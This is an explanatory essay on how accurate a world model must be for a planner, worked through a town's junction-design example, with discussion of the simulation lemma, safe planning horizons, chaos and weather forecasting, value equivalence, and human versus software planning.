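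The loss can be as large as 2e because the model can underestimate one policy's value by e and overestimate another's by e. Suppose e is 20 hours a day, and the model predicts that a signal design and a roundabout would each save 20 hours a day. In reality, the signal design would save 40 and the roundabout would save nothing. If the town breaks the tie by choosing the roundabout, it misses a saving of 40 hours a day.

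If the town knows exactly how the default will perform, the most harm a plan can do falls to e, because the model can be wrong only about the plan. By the same reasoning, if the model is never wrong by more than 20 hours, a design that it predicts will save more than 40 hours can't do harm. If the town knows the default exactly, a predicted saving of more than 20 hours is enough.

These limits hold no matter how many designs the town searches. But e is the largest error among those designs, so searching more of them usually raises e, and can make it very large if the errors are heavy-tailed.

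### How one-step errors add up

The town will seldom know e, because measuring it would mean checking five-year predictions for every policy. It can much more easily check whether the model predicts the next five minutes correctly. The simulation lemma converts this one-step error into a limit on the error in a policy's total value.

The lemma applies to a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the planner sees the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For simplicity, suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1 and that the model is wrong only about the probabilities of the next state.

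Total variation distance, δ, is one way to measure that error. It is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones, ignoring their signs. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that traffic will be flowing in five minutes, 25% that there will be a queue and 5% that there will be gridlock. If the true chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, the differences are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, so δ is 0.1. The two sets of probabilities overlap by the remaining 90%.

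Planning also requires choosing how much later rewards count. With discounting, a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but less. With a γ of 0.9 and equal rewards at every step, the first ten steps contribute 65% of the total value and the first 22 contribute 90%. If the maximum reward is 1 per step, h is also the highest possible total value.

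Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to work out how many times an agent in an unfamiliar environment must try each action in a state before it can trust its model there. For discounted rewards, the number of tries in their guarantee grows as the eighth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 256. This number is an upper bound on the tries needed, so far fewer may be enough.

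In the form that Lobel and Parr give, the original lemma says that the model misjudges a policy's value by at most

δ × h × (h − 1)

At each step, the model's prediction differs from reality with probability at most δ. When it does, the plan can lose at most all later rewards, which are worth h − 1. Summed over all steps with discounting, the expected loss is at most δh(h − 1), so doubling the horizon h roughly quadruples this limit.

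For long horizons, this limit is far too high. It adds a new chance of parting at every step, even though prediction and reality can't part again once they have already done so. Lobel and Parr instead track how likely they are to be still together. After t steps, that probability is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With a δ of 0.01, it is still at least 37% after a hundred steps, although simply adding up the errors would put it at zero. Their limit on the error in a policy's value is

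δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

The table compares the two limits when δ is 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At a horizon of 1,000, the original limit is about ten times the highest value any policy could have, so it rules nothing out.

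Lobel and Parr show that their limit is the lowest possible without further assumptions, because the error equals it in one simple case. Suppose the junction earns a reward of 1 every day forever, but the model predicts a 1% chance each day of permanent gridlock, after which the reward is always 0. With an effective horizon of 100, the junction's true value is 100, but the model's estimate is about 50.

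### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns Lobel and Parr's limit into a rule for how far ahead a planner can look. No reversal can occur in which the model and the real world each prefer a different policy by more than ε, as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here H is the safe horizon, ε is the largest reversal the planner will tolerate, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the model and the world across all states and actions. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1.

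The proof resembles the one for 2e. In a reversal larger than ε, the model's estimate of the difference in value between two policies is off by more than 2ε, so its estimate for at least one of the policies must be off by more than ε. Such a reversal can't happen if Lobel and Parr's limit on this error is no higher than ε, and H is the horizon at which their limit equals ε.

When ε is 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. With a one-step error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11.

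| One-step error, δ | Safe horizon if ε = 1 | Safe horizon if ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 66 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 203 |

A model ten times as accurate has a safe horizon about three times as long, because the potential loss grows with the square of the horizon. The paper gives √(ε/δ) as a simpler and slightly stricter rule.

Under the formula, only short plans are safe when the model is very inaccurate. As δ approaches 1, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, so a planner that tolerates a reversal of ε = 1 can look only about two steps ahead.

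A tolerance of 1 is strict for long plans because it is the most that a single step can be worth, however many steps the plan has. Suppose the town predicts traffic month by month and wants an effective horizon of 60 months. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires an error of at most 0.03 percentage points in each monthly prediction. If the town instead tolerates a reversal worth a tenth of the highest possible total, the error can be 0.19 percentage points. If the tolerance grows with the horizon in this way, ten times the accuracy allows about ten times the horizon. The often-quoted square-root rule therefore depends on the planner tolerating the same absolute loss for short and long plans.

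### Ceilings and actual losses

The simulation lemma and the safe horizon only limit how bad the outcome can be, so a plan that extends far beyond the safe horizon may still be excellent. Lobel and Parr call their limit "tight" because the worst case reaches it, but ordinary cases may not come near it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares its ceiling with the largest reversal in four small examples, including the two from the previous section. All four have an effective horizon of 10:

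| One-step error, δ | Ceiling on reversals | Largest actual reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5.58 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 7.83 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 8.52 | 4.35 |
| 0.81 | 8.79 | 0.66 |

The four examples show that a model can have a large one-step error without misleading a planner at all. They can't establish what is typical, especially since the researchers chose the first two to have no reversals and found the others by computer search.

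The ceilings are so high partly because they assume that any wrong state is as bad as possible. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, points out that predicting the wrong state may not do much harm if the model still assigns it a reasonable reward. If the model predicts a queue of 21 cars and 20 arrive, the total variation distance is at its maximum, but the predicted delay is nearly right.

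The safe horizon also depends on the model's largest error in any state, including states the planner will never reach. Talvitie describes a limit that uses the average error along the path a policy takes. Under this limit, a traffic model's accuracy in dry weather still counts even if the model is useless during floods, as long as the town's plans don't make floods more likely.

The worst case also assumes that any divergence between the model and the real junction has permanent effects. Suppose instead that the junction returns to normal within k steps of any disturbance. Each divergence then adds at most k to the error, and the model misjudges a policy's value by at most about δ × h × k. If k is 3 and δ is 0.01, keeping the error within 1 allows a horizon of 33 steps instead of 11. If δ is 0.001, the horizon is 333 steps.

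A planner that observes the new state after each step and replans can also stop earlier prediction errors from building up, although it can't undo actions it has already taken.

### Why planning less far ahead can work better

Suppose the town cares about the next hundred months but has only a few weeks of traffic counts. Jiang and colleagues show that the town may get better results over the full hundred months by planning as if only the next few months mattered than by planning for all hundred.

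Jiang and colleagues explain this limit as overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in a small sample for real ones. A planner that considers only the next reward always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its predictions of later states can't affect its choice. As the planner looks further ahead, more policies become candidates for the best one, depending on how the world works. A task with ten states and two actions per state has 1,024 possible policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for a long enough horizon, at least 256 of these could each be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, as long as the highest reward isn't available in every state. With so many candidates, one is likely to look good by luck.

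They also prove a limit on the total loss. Let h₀ be the effective horizon that the planner really cares about, h the shorter one it uses when planning, and n the number of times it has observed each action in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is, with high probability, at most

(h₀ − h) + 2ch²/√n

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from trusting a model built from limited data, and it grows with h. The number c depends on how many states, actions and candidate policies there are, but it changes slowly. If we treat c as constant, the sum is smallest when h = √n/(4c). By this rule, a planner with four times as much data should look twice as far ahead, up to h₀.

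In their main experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. For each task, they built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions and planned with various discount factors. The best discount factor for planning was below about 0.65 on average, an effective horizon of less than three steps. It rose with more data, both on average and in almost every individual task.

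The horizon is this short partly because of the tasks. In these random worlds, an action has little influence on where the planner will be ten steps later, so looking that far ahead gains little. Looking far ahead has more to offer when deciding whether to build a bridge, because a bridge changes a town's options for decades.

A second experiment used a game in which a robot collects rock samples. This time the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated games before each move. Looking an intermediate number of steps ahead always earned the most, and the best number of steps increased as the limit rose from 5,000 simulated games to 20,000 and then 100,000. Running too few simulated games can therefore shorten the useful horizon even when the model is right.

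The town can choose its planning horizon without knowing how accurate its model is. It can set aside part of its traffic counts, plan with the rest using several different horizons, and see which plan does best in a model built from the part it set aside. When Jiang and colleagues tried a version of this method on random tasks, it did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data they tested, though no single discount factor did well for all of them.

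The best horizon may also differ between situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained an agent to estimate how much error its model would accumulate from each state, and to look fewer steps ahead where that error was large. With this method, the agent learned more efficiently than with the alternatives tested.

A shorter horizon has drawbacks too. Suppose roadworks would add 100 hours a day to a town's total travel time for one year, after which the new junction would save 40 hours a day. The project breaks even after three and a half years, so a town that counts only the next three years will reject it. A short horizon can also make neglect look attractive, because a town that stops maintaining its bridges saves money at once and pays for repairs much later. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound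 Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, show that when the model is accurate, such losses have upper limits that depend on features of the rewards and of how the world moves between states.

### When errors grow exponentially

In some systems, small errors multiply. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. If you start at 0.300 and your friend starts at 0.301, you are 0.002 apart after one step, 0.004 apart after two and about 0.26 apart after eight. After ten steps, you can infer almost nothing about your number from your friend's, even though you both followed the same rule exactly.

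A system that behaves like this is chaotic. If the initial error is E₀ and it doubles every D days, then after t days it is

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/D)

The prediction stops being useful when the error reaches some size Eₘ. Solving for t gives the time until then:

t = D × log₂(Eₘ/E₀)

Making the first measurement ten times as accurate divides E₀ by ten, which adds D × log₂(10), or about 3.3D, to t. Each further tenfold improvement adds the same amount. If errors double every day, that is only about 3.3 days.

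Improving the equations without improving the measurements may achieve little. Suppose the measurements start with an error of size E₀, and the model adds a new error of the same size each time the existing error doubles. After n doublings, the total error is (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) × E₀, roughly twice what it would be with perfect equations. Perfect equations would therefore extend the forecast by only about one doubling time.

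The next table compares this kind of growth with the safe horizon. For the chaotic system, the error is measured as a share of the whole range of possible outcomes. It doubles at every step, and the prediction fails when the error reaches 100%.

| Error | Safe horizon, reversal of at most 1 | Safe horizon, reversal of at most a tenth of the total | Steps until a chaotic prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
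| 10% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 11 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 112 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 1,112 | 13 |

The columns measure different errors, so their results don't conflict. The safe horizons depend on how often the model's next-step predictions are wrong, while the chaotic column depends on how precisely the planner knows the starting point. In a deterministic chaotic system, if the planner's starting point is slightly wrong, the exact state it predicts is almost always wrong too, so total variation distance is the wrong measure.

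### The weather

In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one.

Weather forecasting gives a rough test of the formula. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran detailed global simulations from slightly different starting points. They estimated that forecasts of day-to-day weather are useful for about ten days, and that cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth would extend this by up to five days. By the formula, a five-day gain corresponds to errors that double about every day and a half.

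Later improvements may add less than five days each, because small weather systems change faster than large ones. Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit how far ahead weather can be forecast. Suppose errors need a time T to spread from systems 500 kilometres across to those 1,000 kilometres across. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size shortens that time to 63% of its previous value. Observing ever smaller systems then extends the forecast by T + 0.63T + 0.40T and so on, which never exceeds 2.7T, however detailed the measurements. Forecasters usually put the limit at about two weeks.

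Machine-learned models have improved forecasts within this range. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physics-based model and reported that it was up to 20% better on some measures. If errors double every day and a half, cutting them by 20% lets a forecast reach about half a day further ahead with the same accuracy.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, challenged the two-week limit on weather forecasts. They took GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts for 2020 matched the actual weather. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and the forecasts remained better than chance for more than 30 days. Nobody could make such a forecast in advance, because the adjustment uses the later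 weather. Vonich and Hakim meant to show only that good enough starting conditions exist.

The result is stronger evidence about GraphCast than about the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, after four days, so some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's errors. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that very small disturbances grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather compared with physics-based models. If GraphCast has the same flaw, it will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

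Chaos limits a plan only if the plan depends on details that become unpredictable. July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature at noon on a particular day next July. The town's objective is an average over weekdays five years from now, so the engineer doesn't have to predict the queue on any particular morning. But closing the junction for repairs on the one dry day of a wet month requires a forecast for each day, so the town can't usefully plan it much more than a week ahead.

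## Which errors in a model matter for the plan?

The forum post *More accurate models can be worse* describes a hungry tourist whose map of a city's restaurants and sights is replaced with a book listing every resident's home. The book contains far more accurate information about the city than the map did, and a machine-learning model that had absorbed it could well score higher on a test of facts about the city, but the book won't help the tourist find somewhere to eat.

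A more accurate model can be less useful even on average across many different goals, as the post's second example shows. The villain locks the tourist in a room that kills anyone who enters the wrong password, and offers to swap the address book for a library about the room. The tourist accepts. The library describes the saws and the poison gas in great detail, but the password was on page 152 of the address book. Almost every goal requires getting out alive, so the address book was the better model for almost all of them.

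In both examples, one source of information replaces another. If the villain had given the tourist the book and left him the map, a calibrated tourist would have lost nothing, by Good's theorem. One commenter objected that accuracy always means accuracy on some set of questions, and that the natural set is the questions the planner asks when deciding what to do. The post's author replied that developers usually measure accuracy on samples of data, which may have little to do with those questions.

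### Models that are interchangeable for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when two models are equally good for a planner's purposes. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a calculation that many planners repeat to work out how good a policy is. A value function v gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. For a policy π, the update replaces the number for state s with

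T_π v(s) = the average of r + γ × v(s′)

where r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the actions the policy might take and the next states the model predicts.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will make the same choices with either model.

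Suppose traffic at the junction will flow freely, queue on the north arm or queue on the south arm. The true chances are 50%, 40% and 10%, but the model gives 50%, 10% and 40%. If free flow is worth 10 and a queue on either arm is worth 6, the average value is 8 with either set of chances, so the error makes no difference. If the model were this wrong in every state, its total variation distance from the truth would be 0.3 in each. With an effective horizon of 10 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the simulation lemma would guarantee only that the error in a policy's value is at most 7.3 out of a possible 10.

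Now suppose a hospital opens on the north arm, so a queue there is worth only 3. The true average falls to 6.8, but the model's average falls only to 7.7. The model's predictions haven't changed, but it is no longer equivalent to the true model.

Adding policies or value functions to the sets leaves fewer equivalent models. Grimm and colleagues show that if the sets include all policies and all value functions, only the true model qualifies. Smaller sets can allow many other models. For example, specifying all the transition probabilities for ten states and two actions takes 180 separate numbers. If a model must give correct updates for three independent value functions under every policy, up to 140 of these numbers can still vary freely. Requiring correct updates for ten independent value functions determines all 180.

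Grimm and colleagues also prove that the model that fits the data best may not be value equivalent to the true one, even when the planner could have learned a model that is. A small model can't represent everything, and ordinary training trades off accuracy across all the details of the world, including those that don't affect any decision.

Grimm and colleagues compared two ways of training models of limited size. One fitted the data as closely as possible, and the other matched the value updates that the real environment would produce, which makes a model "value-equivalent". On tasks that involved finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart, plans made with the value-equivalent models generally earned more reward, especially when the models were very small. They argue that value equivalence also helps explain the success of MuZero, whose model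 predicts quantities useful for choosing moves instead of every detail of the game.

### The same total error in different places

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested what happens when a model's total error stays the same but falls on different features of the world. Their world is an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has 60 steps to fetch a key, open the door and reach a goal on the other side.

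Twelve numbers describe the state of this world. Only six are relevant to the task: the two coordinates of the agent, the two coordinates of the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are a colour that stays fixed during each attempt, a switch that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two stray objects that move at random.

To measure total error, the researchers had each model predict ten steps ahead and averaged its squared errors over all twelve features. For decision-relevant error, they averaged over only the six relevant features, weighting each by how much changing it alters the value of the best policy. Equal weights worked just as well.

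The planner was the same for every model. It tried every possible sequence of the next few moves in the model and used an exact table of values to score the state each sequence led to. It then made the first move of the best sequence and planned again from the agent's real position.

The researchers compared 55 models. They made 48 by adding random noise to the true rules of the world, with separate noise levels for relevant and irrelevant features. The other seven were neural networks trained on data. The planner looked four moves ahead (256 sequences) with the noisy models and two moves ahead (16 sequences) with the networks. Across all 55 models, planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error. A correlation of −1 would mean that a model with less error always did better.

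| Noise added to the true rules | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant features only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant features | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Irrelevant features only, much more noise | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. The fourth has about twelve times the total error of the third, yet planning with it works as well as planning with the true rules.

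This result follows partly from the design, because the planner used only the relevant features and noise on the others couldn't affect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on relevant features by definition. The weak correlation for total error also reflects how much irrelevant noise the researchers chose to add. If the models' errors all fell on the same features in the same proportions, total error would rank the models as well as error on the relevant features.

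### Flat, then a collapse

More noise on the relevant features did no damage at first:

| Noise per step, in cells | 0 to 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 97% | 93% | 85% | 69% | 46% | 37% |

The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so an error of less than half a cell usually disappears. But errors build up over the four imagined moves. If they add, noise of 0.10 per step puts a coordinate in the wrong cell about 1% of the time by the fourth move, and noise of 0.25 does so about 32% of the time. The same noise did less harm to planners that looked only one or two moves ahead.

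A more accurate model may bring no benefit if the old one was already accurate enough to pick the right action. The same improvement could help a great deal when the planner's performance still depends strongly on the model's accuracy.

### When the task changes

In a second task, the colour mattered because it determined which of two cells was the goal. The other cell was a hazard that ended the attempt with a reward of −1. One model had noise only on the colour, and another had equally strong noise only on the switch. Total error was 0.310 with the colour noise and 0.333 with the switch noise.

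In the original task, both models succeeded 97% of the time. In the new task, the model with noise on the switch still succeeded 97% of the time, but the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, even though its total error was lower. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the models' rankings, although the two models had tied in the original task.

In the original task, a failed attempt caused regret but no harm, because it earned zero, the same as standing still. In the new task, 35 of the 240 attempts with noise on the colour did cause harm, because they ended in the hazard, which is worse than standing still. Planning still did much better than standing still on average, with 197 attempts reaching the goal and an average reward of about 0.68.

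A model can also be accurate for some policies but not others. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by He and others, which found that MuZero's model was accurate for the kind of play it had trained on but generalised poorly to unfamiliar policies.

### What decision-relevant error misses

Neither error measure reliably ranked the seven trained networks by success. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so networks with more error tended to succeed slightly more often, though seven networks are too few to show much. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, succeeded only 4% of the time. Its training had ignored the irrelevant features, and its predictions drifted into states unlike any in the training data. A network trained on all features equally had a decision-relevant error of 0.076 and succeeded 75% of the time.

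A model can also have a small average error but be wrong about a rare event that is crucial to the plan. The researchers trained another network on random moves, which seldom led to the key. Its average error was small on every relevant feature, but it never learned that the agent carries the key after reaching it. The planner therefore could not find a way through the door, and the agent never reached the goal. The best of the seven networks, with 79% success, was trained with extra weight on picking up the key and opening the door.

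Using the measure also requires knowing which features are relevant. When Wang and colleagues estimated this from data, they assigned about 40% of the weight to irrelevant features, and the resulting measure predicted success no better than total error. Wrongly counting colour as relevant weakened the correlation among the 48 noisy models from −0.98 to −0.45. Leaving out three of the six relevant features did not weaken it, but only because the noise affected all six alike. The researchers caution that they tested only a small grid and one planner with an exact table of values, so models that work from images may behave differently.

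### Errors that all the options share

Even an error on a relevant feature may not matter if it affects every option in the same way. Suppose three designs would actually lose 300, 340 and 380 hours a day, and the model predicts 130, 150 and 170. The predictions are off by up to 210 hours, but they still rank the designs correctly.

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measure the error that remains after removing this harmless part. Let ĉₖ be the predicted cost of option k and cₖ its true cost. They choose a positive number a and a number b that bring a × ĉₖ + b as close as possible to cₖ for all the options. If D is the largest remaining gap, the planner's choice costs at most 2D more than the best option. For the three designs, doubling each prediction and adding 40 gives the true cost, so D is zero.

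They tested the idea on models that predict the results of a simulated robot's actions from images. Extra training reduced prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but in the first set of tests it clearly improved the choice of actions in only seven. In two combinations, prediction error fell by 23%. In later tests, the extra training closed 57% of the gap between the original model's choices and choices made with the true outcomes in one of these combinations, but only 8% in the other. Across all 18, the improvement in choices was more closely correlated with the fall in a version of the remaining error (rank correlation 0.82) than with the fall in prediction error (0.61).

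An error in predicted position can still mislead a planner when it is the same for every option. If a navigator thinks every route ends 100 metres further east than it does, the route that seems to end at the hotel actually ends 100 metres west of it. This may explain the mixed results in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026). Shared error made up most of the total error in 14 of the paper's 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those, correcting only the errors specific to each option ranked the options better than correcting only the shared error. But in a separate test that carried out the chosen actions, correcting the shared error helped more on two tasks.

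Shared errors are also dangerous when the estimate for the default doesn't contain them. Suppose the town knows from its own records that leaving the junction alone will cause 400 hours of delay a day. The model in the example would predict 205 hours for a design that would actually cause 450. If that were the best design available, the town would build it and add 50 hours of delay a day.

### A less accurate model that reached distant goals

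*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from images and predicts a compressed description of what comes next. The task, TwoRoom, is to move a dot to a goal in an arena with two rooms and one door. The planner looks for actions whose predicted compressed description is close to the goal's.

Singh tested each version on the same 50 near goals and 50 distant goals. A near goal was the dot's position 25 frames later in a recording, and a distant goal was its position 100 frames later. In the table, a model that predicts that nothing moves would have a one-step error of 1.

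| Version | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps | Distant goals, 50 steps | Distant goals, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

For near goals, the more accurate versions did better, though the differences could be due to chance. For distant goals, the least accurate version did best by a wide margin. With 50 steps, the two more accurate versions finished further from the goal on average than random moves did, because they tended to overshoot.

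Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to more extreme actions, but didn't test this. The early version also used one frame of context, while the other two used three, and Singh says that three versions are too few to separate the effect of context from that of accuracy. The early version also had different training settings, and each of Singh's own versions came from a single training run. So the experiment shows that one-step accuracy can be a poor guide to planning over long distances, but doesn't show that accuracy caused the failures.

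The planner's horizon may be part of the explanation. Each plan covered 25 steps, so most of the distant goals were probably well beyond its end. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found, in tests with similar models, that a model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined path. If the planner scores faraway states misleadingly, better one-step predictions won't correct the scoring.

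### How to state an accuracy requirement

An accuracy requirement for a planner's model should limit the error in the predicted *difference* in value between any two options, including the default. If that error is at most ε, the option the model ranks first is at most ε worse than the best option or the default. If the predicted value of each option is wrong by at most e, then ε is at most 2e, the limit from the previous section, but it can be much smaller when the model makes similar errors on all the options.

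The town could require its model to predict the difference in daily hours lost between any two options, including leaving the junction alone, to within 20 hours, five years ahead. This requirement specifies the objective, the options and the horizon, which "the model must be 95% accurate" does not. If the council later decides to count noise on Mill Lane or to consider a bypass, it has to check the model again.

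Checking such a requirement is difficult because the town can build only one design, whereas Lu and colleagues could try all 128 options in a simulator. The planner's success rate is a poor substitute because it also depends on how widely the planner searches and how often it replans. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied a planner that solved 91% of its mazes. At the end of a wide search for a single plan, the model's top-scoring candidate succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 77% for a random choice from the other remaining candidates. The model's scores had helped the search find good candidates but didn't help choose among those that remained.

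The town could instead test the model on similar junctions where other towns built different designs or made no changes. Those tests should include rare events that could change which design is best, such as a flood that closes the main bridge, because a model can be badly wrong about them and still have a low average error.

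## How accurate must a model be to plan better than a skilled human?

A requirement such as "within 20 hours of the truth" is absolute, but the town needs a relative standard to decide whether software, rather than its engineer, should choose the junction design. The software only has to choose better than she does, so how accurate its model must be depends on how good her judgement is and how many designs each of them can compare.

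### Trading accuracy for search

Suppose the engineer has time to judge ten designs, and her estimates have a correlation of 0.8 with the designs' true values. The software judges 1,000 designs from the same pool. True values and errors are normally distributed, and the errors are independent of the true values. By the formula for the best of n options, the engineer's choice is on average 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23 standard deviations better than the average design. The software's choice is on average ρ × 3.24 better, where ρ is the correlation between its estimates and the truth. It therefore beats the engineer if

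ρ > 1.23 / 3.24 = 0.38

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in true value that the estimates account for. The engineer's estimates account for 64% of the variation, and the software can match her with estimates that account for 14%.

| Designs the software compares | Correlation it needs to match the engineer |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 |
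| 1,000,000 | 0.25 |

These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't come from measurements of real engineers. The benefit of comparing more designs shrinks as their number grows. Going from ten designs to a hundred lowers the required correlation by 0.31, while going from a thousand to a million lowers it by only 0.13. The required correlation rises if the engineer has time to compare more designs herself. If she can compare forty, software that compares 1,000 needs a correlation of 0.53.

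Software can choose a better design than the engineer and still make the junction worse. If the present junction is again 1.5 standard deviations better than the average new design, software that compares 1,000 designs needs a correlation of only 0.38 to beat the engineer on average, but 0.46 to improve on the present junction.

### What can undo the advantage

The calculation assumes that the model's errors are equally large for every design. In an earlier example, the errors were ten times as large for unusual layouts as for the rest. The overall correlation between the model's predictions and the true values was 0.52, above the threshold of 0.38. The design it rated highest out of 1,000 should have been worth 1.68 according to the formula, but it was worth 0.49, well below the engineer's 1.23.

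The two pools of designs may also differ in quality. An experienced engineer doesn't pick her ten designs at random, because she has already ruled out hundreds of bad ones without noticing. If the software's designs are one standard deviation worse on average than hers, and it searches 1,000 of them, its model needs a correlation of 0.69. If they are two standard deviations worse, the model needs 0.997, so even a nearly perfect model would need a longer search to make up for the poorer pool.

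The engineer can also use the software. Suppose its correlation is 0.38, so that it and the engineer do equally well alone. The software picks the ten most promising of the 1,000 designs, and she chooses among those using her own judgement. If her errors are unrelated to the software's, their joint choice is worth about 2.1, compared with 1.23 for either alone. The software would need a correlation of about 0.65 to do as well without her.

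This benefit disappears if the software becomes accurate enough. With a correlation of 0.95, its top-ranked option is worth about 3.1 on average. If the engineer still makes the final choice from its top ten and ignores its scores, the average falls to about 2.85. She would do better to give its scores most of the weight, and as the software improved further, her own opinion would eventually add almost nothing.

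### Games with exact rules

In the 1990s and 2000s, a person and a chess engine playing as a team could consistently beat engines playing alone, according to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and presume that the human would now add nothing. Even the best human players have no real chance against software on an ordinary laptop.

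Chess suits machines because the rules determine exactly how each move changes the board, so errors in that part of the model don't build up, however far ahead the program looks. As Barak and Edelman point out, the legal moves are also few, and a program in training can return to an earlier position and try something else. A town that rebuilds a junction and waits five years to see the results can't return to the same starting point to test another design.

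A planner that knows the exact rules of a game can still make mistakes, because it can't follow every line of play to the end and has to estimate who is winning in the positions where it stops. Programs such as AlphaZero learn to make these estimates from experience, and the estimates can be wrong. Researchers have found simple strategies that beat strong Go programs by steering the game into positions the programs misjudge. The programs still beat strong players who play normally, so a planner can be far better than people overall and still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

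MuZero's success with a learned model shows that a planner doesn't need the exact rules in advance. But MuZero could practise on as many games as it needed, each with a clear result. A model of a town's traffic has to learn from a few junctions that keep changing while it learns.

### Does skill stop paying beyond some horizon?

Barak and Edelman argue that machines may never be much better than people at long-term strategy. They are responding to the fear that AI systems will take control from humanity, but their core argument applies to any planner.

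A better forecaster's advantage grows at first as forecasts reach further ahead, because prediction gets harder. But many real systems are chaotic, so their details become unpredictable past some horizon. Even the best forecaster then does no better than a simple rule, such as assuming average weather for the time of year. More skill therefore helps most at intermediate horizons. Barak and Edelman cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but where it is still possible to beat guessing.

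Barak and Edelman also think that a machine that plans for the long term will compete with people who have machines for short-term work, rather than with people working alone, as most comparisons assume. Short-term work here means work that others can judge on its own merits once it is done, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. If one firm has a human chief executive and AI engineers, and AI runs another firm entirely with equally good engineers, the second firm gains only if its AI chief executive can find long-term strategies that a person with AI advisers would miss. They expect this advantage to be small or absent.

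They support this with cognitive test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85. They argue that if running a company depended mainly on the ability to process information, its leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

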